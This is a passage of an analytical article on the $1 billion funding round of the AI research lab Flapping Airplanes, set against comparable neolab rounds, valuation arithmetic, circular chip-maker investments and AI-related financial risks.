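The parties also have not said whether the round included any purchase of existing shares. Founders and early employees sometimes sell shares in a large round, and that money goes to them rather than to the company. If that happened here, the lab received less than the full $1 billion.

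No agreement by the lab to buy or rent chips is public, but such a commitment could matter as much as the price of the shares. A long contract guarantees supply, which is useful if Asher Spector is right about shortages, but it also fixes the cost. If the lab agreed to rent 10,000 GPUs for three years at $3 an hour and the market price then fell to $2, it would pay $263 million more than a competitor that rented at the new price. Nvidia is a shareholder, so if the lab committed to using its chips, some of Nvidia's investment would return to it as revenue.

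The company does not appear to have announced a product, a research result or any further terms of the round in November or early December 2026.

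## Other research labs funded before they had products, and the dispute over their prices

The press calls companies like Flapping Airplanes neolabs, new AI companies that do research before building products. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley venture firm, counted 119 that had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), which carries a Chinese version of the firm's report. Most had no revenue. Rojas cites a narrower count of 29 labs founded since June 2024, with $23 billion between them. Both counts give an average of about $790 million per lab, so a $1 billion round is much less unusual among neolabs than among young companies in general, although a few very large rounds raise that average.

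### Comparable rounds

| Lab | Date of round | Amount | Valuation | Founders' background | Research aim | Product status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two others | Safe AI that far exceeds human abilities | None by late October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer | AI that customers can adapt | A customization service and a model |
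| AMI Labs | March 2026 | About $1 billion | $3.5 billion sought in December 2025 | Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta | World models, which predict how a scene will change | None; only research planned for the first year |
| Ineffable Intelligence | First half of 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | AI that learns in simulations without human data | None |
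| Flourish | June 2026 | $500 million | $2.5 billion | A neuroscientist and a former Amazon executive | Brain-inspired models that use less energy | None; breakthrough expected within five years |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | Two Stanford researchers and a former Neuralink employee | Models that learn from less data | None |
| Mirendil | November 2026 | $1 billion | $5 billion discussed in September | Researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere | AI agents that do AI research | A research platform; no revenue disclosed |
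| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | About $10 billion planned | Jeff Dean and other former Google researchers | Agents that run experiments in science and engineering | Early results shown to a few companies |

Three of these valuations are unconfirmed. The AMI Labs figure is LeCun's target, which Fortune reported before the company launched. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) takes Mirendil's figure from reports of talks. Discovery Loop left its valuation out of its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026).

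Flapping Airplanes stands out for its founders. 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts at least nine AI companies that reached $1 billion within six months of their founding in 2026, and argues that investors had little to price except the founders' careers. Most of the labs in the table have a founder who was already famous for work at a large company. The Spector brothers had only just left their doctoral programs, yet investors paid more for their lab than for Silver's or Reardon's. (Thomas Reardon, the neuroscientist at Flourish, helped create Internet Explorer and sold his previous company to Meta.)

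### What became of the two earlier labs

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the closest precedent because it is working on a similar problem. Sutskever thinks one of the most basic flaws of current models is that they generalize much worse than people do, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). SSI published no research in its first two years. In July 2026 it announced that its research was now worth scaling, and that an investment from Nvidia would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. Neither company disclosed the amount, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), but Chen's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion Bet on Ilya Sutskever* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion.

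Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left for Meta in 2025. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI's first model was close. Two months later, SSI had still released nothing, according to Rojas. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its research has worked, more than two years after it began.

Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service for customizing models, and in July 2026 it released Inkling, a model that anyone can download. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admits Inkling is not the best model available. Rojas reports that by September the company's revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

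That month, the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. At $100 million of revenue, that valuation is at least 400 times a year's sales. An early version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* gave the amount as $1 billion or more, and most outlets repeated that figure after the story changed, so figures from talks need some caution. In November the company was still preparing the round. By then a third of its team had left and some of its founders had joined competitors, according to Стаценко (2026) in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

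Thinking Machines built its product by fairly ordinary means, training its model on 45 trillion tokens, 15,000 times the 3 billion that a person might see by adulthood. The company is good evidence that a neolab can turn money into a working model, but it gives little reason to think one can invent a new way of learning.

It also suggests that Flapping Airplanes could afford to build a conventional model if its own research failed. At the chip price and utilization assumed earlier for the lab's experiments, a single training run the size of Inkling's would cost about $23 million. Mirendil has reported that one researcher, working with AI agents, trained a smaller-budget model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million, including the experiments that led up to it. A conventional model from Flapping Airplanes would have to compete with models that customers can download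 for free, including Inkling.

### Rounds with two prices

Some headline valuations are higher than the average price investors paid. Ineffable Intelligence sold its seed shares in two batches, according to 虎嗅网's *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, the company raised $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, giving it the $5.1 billion post-money valuation in the headlines.

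If the company issued no other shares, the first batch was initially 16.7% of it ($11 million ÷ $66 million) and was worth about $667 million at the second price. The two batches together cost $1.11 billion and made up about 34.6% of the company, equivalent to buying at a $3.2 billion valuation.

Brendan Foody is the chief executive of Mercor, one of the companies that Index credits Ben Spector with helping. He accuses Sequoia and other leading firms of using such deals to mislead people. He thinks founders use the high figure to impress employees and later investors. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, calls the accusation unfair because the later investors freely offered a price far above what the early ones would have paid. A person familiar with the deal told Forbes that Sequoia invested most of its money at the higher price.

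Maguire's reply is reasonable about the later investors, who could refuse the deal, but less convincing about employees. Startups often pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. People who join after the announcement get options priced closer to the headline valuation than to the average, so they gain less if the company does well.

The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes another such deal, in which Gimlet Labs raised $300 million in three batches at a headline valuation of about $3 billion, 16 times its last recorded valuation. Nobody has reported more than one price in Flapping Airplanes' October round, but the company's seed round may have included an earlier sale at a lower price.

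### Why investors pay these prices

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to pay for all the rest, so they can back Flapping Airplanes without believing it is the most likely to succeed. Several of its backers have also put money into competing ideas. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) lists GV and Lux among the investors in Flourish, whose interest in the brain overlaps with Flapping Airplanes'. Kleiner Perkins bought shares in Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop within about six weeks. Index and Sequoia also own part of Ineffable.

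They also think few people can do this work. Leonis compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers who have left big companies. A high price can help with recruiting, since candidates may see it as a sign that the company has the money to last and that other people take it seriously. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion with a founding team of 43, or $28 million per person. Flapping Airplanes raised about $42 million per person, if it had 24 staff.

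But the investors own shares in a company that its researchers can leave. Startups usually make employees wait several years to earn all their shares, which gives them a reason to stay. A third of the team at Thinking Machines left despite whatever incentives the company offered.

The strongest part of the investors' case is the size of the possible reward. Leonis argues that AI research can reach paying customers within months of a breakthrough, while other deep research often takes a decade and needs factories or regulatory approval. It cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a research organization can become a huge business. The Information puts the computing deals that Anthropic signed in 11 months at $517 billion. A method that cut this bill by 10% would save about $52 billion. If the inventor could charge a tenth of the saving, it would collect $5.2 billion from one customer, roughly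 what investors think Flapping Airplanes is worth.

This example is generous because contracts of that size run for years, a method may save money on only some of the work, and Anthropic has its own engineers looking for the same savings. But it shows why investors might accept a small chance of success.

### The chance of success that investors need

Whether the chance is big enough depends on the price. Suppose the investors who bought shares at a $6 billion post-money valuation want 20% a year, expect to wait seven years and get nothing if the lab fails. If it succeeds, it will be worth $100 billion. The lab will also have to sell more shares before then. Three more rounds that each sell about a sixth of the company would shrink an existing stake by about 40%, which investors call dilution. The chance of success at which the investment just earns the required return is:

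chance = valuation × (1 + required return)^years ÷ [exit value × (1 − dilution)]

At 20% a year, $6 billion grows to $21.5 billion in seven years. If the October shareholders had owned the whole company in October, their part of the $100 billion would be $60 billion. The lab therefore needs a 36% chance of success ($21.5 billion ÷ $60 billion).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of success needed |
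|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Exit value of $50 billion | 72% |
| Exit value of $200 billion | 18% |
| Exit value of $500 billion | 7% |
| Dilution of 20% | 27% |
| Dilution of 60% | 54% |
| Required return of 10% a year | 19% |
| Required return of 30% a year | 63% |
| Five years to exit | 25% |
| Ten years to exit | 62% |
| Investors get all their money back if the lab fails | 29% |

Exit value matters most, because investors can plausibly disagree about it by a factor of ten. If the exit value is below about $36 billion, even certain success would return less than 20% a year. Time matters more than one might expect for a lab whose backers talk about five-to-ten-year projects. Protection against failure helps surprisingly little, since an investor who wanted $3.58 after seven years would get only $1 back. If the $6 billion was a pre-money valuation, the figure in the first line of the table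 rises to 42%.

The argument about rare winners is also weaker at a higher price. At the October price, a success worth $100 billion returns ten times the investment. A fund that put equal amounts into ten such labs and had one winner would only get its money back. To earn 20% a year, it would need that winner to be worth about $358 billion. The seed investors bought at a valuation of $1.5 billion. If that was a post-money figure, the same $100 billion success would return about 33 times their money, even after the October round diluted them too. At that return, one winner in ten would nearly be enough to earn 20% a year.

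If larger versions of today's models keep improving quickly, several of the labs' alternatives could also become unnecessary at once. A fund with stakes in ten neolabs therefore spreads its risk less widely than one with stakes in ten unrelated companies.

### Prices without results

The critics' basic complaint is that every input in that calculation is a guess. Investors in an established company can start from its sales and profits and argue about growth, but a neolab has no such figures. Mikael Johnsson called AI companies' valuations flawed and wrote of their "unravelling" in a February 2026 commentary for Fortune. Three months earlier, Fortune had reported that AI startups were doubling and tripling in value within months through successive funding rounds.

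Investors in biotechnology also pay for years of research before any sales, but Leonis points out that clinical trials guide them. A drug that passes one phase of testing is worth more because its chance of reaching patients has measurably improved. Neolabs have no agreed equivalent. Leonis found that investors' enthusiasm in one round can become a reason for a higher price in the next, even if the lab has produced no new evidence.

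Some buyers may profit even if the research fails. The Forbes article describes late investors who expect to resell their shares at a higher price while the market is hot, which is a bet on what other investors will pay. If Thinking Machines completes its round at $40 billion, people who bought at a $12 billion valuation could sell for more than three times what they paid, whatever the company is worth in ten years.

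The usual reply is that investors see private results. Index had known the Spectors for years, and according to Chen, SSI gave Nvidia a rare look inside the lab before the investment. This is a fair point, since a lab's research may work even if there is no public evidence of it. But outsiders can't check the private results, and the people who have seen them usually own shares.

Flapping Airplanes could offer better evidence without revealing its methods by training a model on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and letting an independent group measure the model's loss on text the lab had never seen. The best ensemble from Kim and colleagues' study would be a natural comparison and would cost little to run. Matching the ensemble's loss with a tenth of the text would be better evidence about the lab's prospects than another funding round at a higher price.

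A successful lab would face competitors with far more money. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built the first hugely popular chatbot on it. An idea for training models on less data might need only a few lines of code, and an employee who understands it could take it to a larger company, which could combine it with its own chips, data and customers.

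Secrecy gives some protection. SSI has published nothing, and a year's head start could be valuable in such a fast-moving field. A competitor might also prefer to buy the lab, which would suit the investors if the price were high enough. In the example above, though, a $20 billion sale after seven years and 40% dilution would return only twice what October's investors paid at the $6 billion valuation, or about 10% a year.

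### Chip makers that invest in their customers

Nvidia invested in four of the nine fast-growing companies that 虎嗅网 counted, and it also owns part of Flapping Airplanes. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a significant investment from Nvidia and a plan to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems. Nvidia would supply about half of Thinking Machines Lab's next round, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion, according to Dina. Google likewise both invests in Mirendil and supplies it with cloud computing.

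Critics call this circular because some of the money comes back to the supplier as sales. Suppose a chip maker buys $500 million of a lab's shares, and the lab spends $400 million of that on chips that cost $100 million to make. The chip maker has spent $600 million and received $400 million back, so the shares have cost it a net $200 million. It could therefore accept a valuation that an ordinary investor would refuse. The deal also adds $400 million to the chip maker's reported sales, so people who look only at sales might overestimate independent demand.

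The discount disappears if the chip maker could have sold the same chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, it gives up another sale to supply the lab, so the shares cost it the full $500 million. A supplier also has an ordinary reason to invest, since it understands what its customers are building. Circular deals are most worrying if the shortage ends, because the chip maker then has more reason to finance buyers and the labs have less reason to hoard chips.

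So far, this objection carries limited weight for Flapping Airplanes. Index and Lux led the round, and neither sells chips. Nobody has published the size of Nvidia's stake or any agreement by the lab to buy Nvidia's products. Nvidia's investment is still poor evidence that the price is right, since Nvidia may value the business relationship more than the shares.

### How the Bank of England's warning differs

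In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

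Borrowing spreads losses more widely than selling shares does. The owners of a $1 billion data center might put in $200 million and borrow the other $800 million. If its value falls to $700 million and they can't repay the loans, they lose their whole investment and the lenders lose $100 million. A lender that has itself borrowed heavily may then struggle to pay its own debts, or sell other assets in a hurry and push their prices down.

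Flapping Airplanes sold shares, so it owes its investors no interest or repayment. If it fails, they can lose the $1 billion. That loss, or a smaller one from overpaying, would fall mainly on them and on the pension funds, endowments and wealthy people who typically supply venture firms' money. They chose a risky investment and usually hold many others.

The two risks can still combine. A cloud company might borrow to build a data center because neolabs have promised to rent it for years. If several of those labs failed together, the company would lose their rent and still owe its lenders. Rojas makes a related point, that suppliers are spending billions on capacity for labs whose research may stall. One lab with $1 billion is too small to cause much damage this way, but the 119 labs in Leonis's count have together raised nearly a hundred times as much.

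### What a handful of cases can show

Earlier research-first labs had very different outcomes. OpenAI started in 2015 and began selling access to its models in 2020. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, about four years after it was founded. In 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team of Adept, which had raised more than $400 million. Of the two older labs in the table, Thinking Machines and SSI, only Thinking Machines has shipped products. Some of its founders have left, as has one of SSI's.

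These cases are too few to give a success rate, and they are a skewed sample, because people bring up OpenAI for having succeeded while many failed labs closed without much notice. Success can also mean different things. Thinking Machines may have made its first investors a lot of money on paper, but Inkling doesn't test a claim like Flapping Airplanes', that models can learn from far less data.

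The outcomes of two labs, even if fully known, would reveal little about the odds of success. If each lab had a 36% chance of success, as the October price requires in the main example, both would fail 41% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, both would fail 81% of the time, so two failures would be consistent with either figure. Ten finished cases would make the difference easier to see. At most one lab would succeed about 74% of the time at a 10% chance, but only 8% of the time at 36%. These calculations assume that the labs succeed or fail independently. Most of the labs in the table raised their money in 2026, and Flourish expects to need up to five years, so ten finished cases are probably a long way off.
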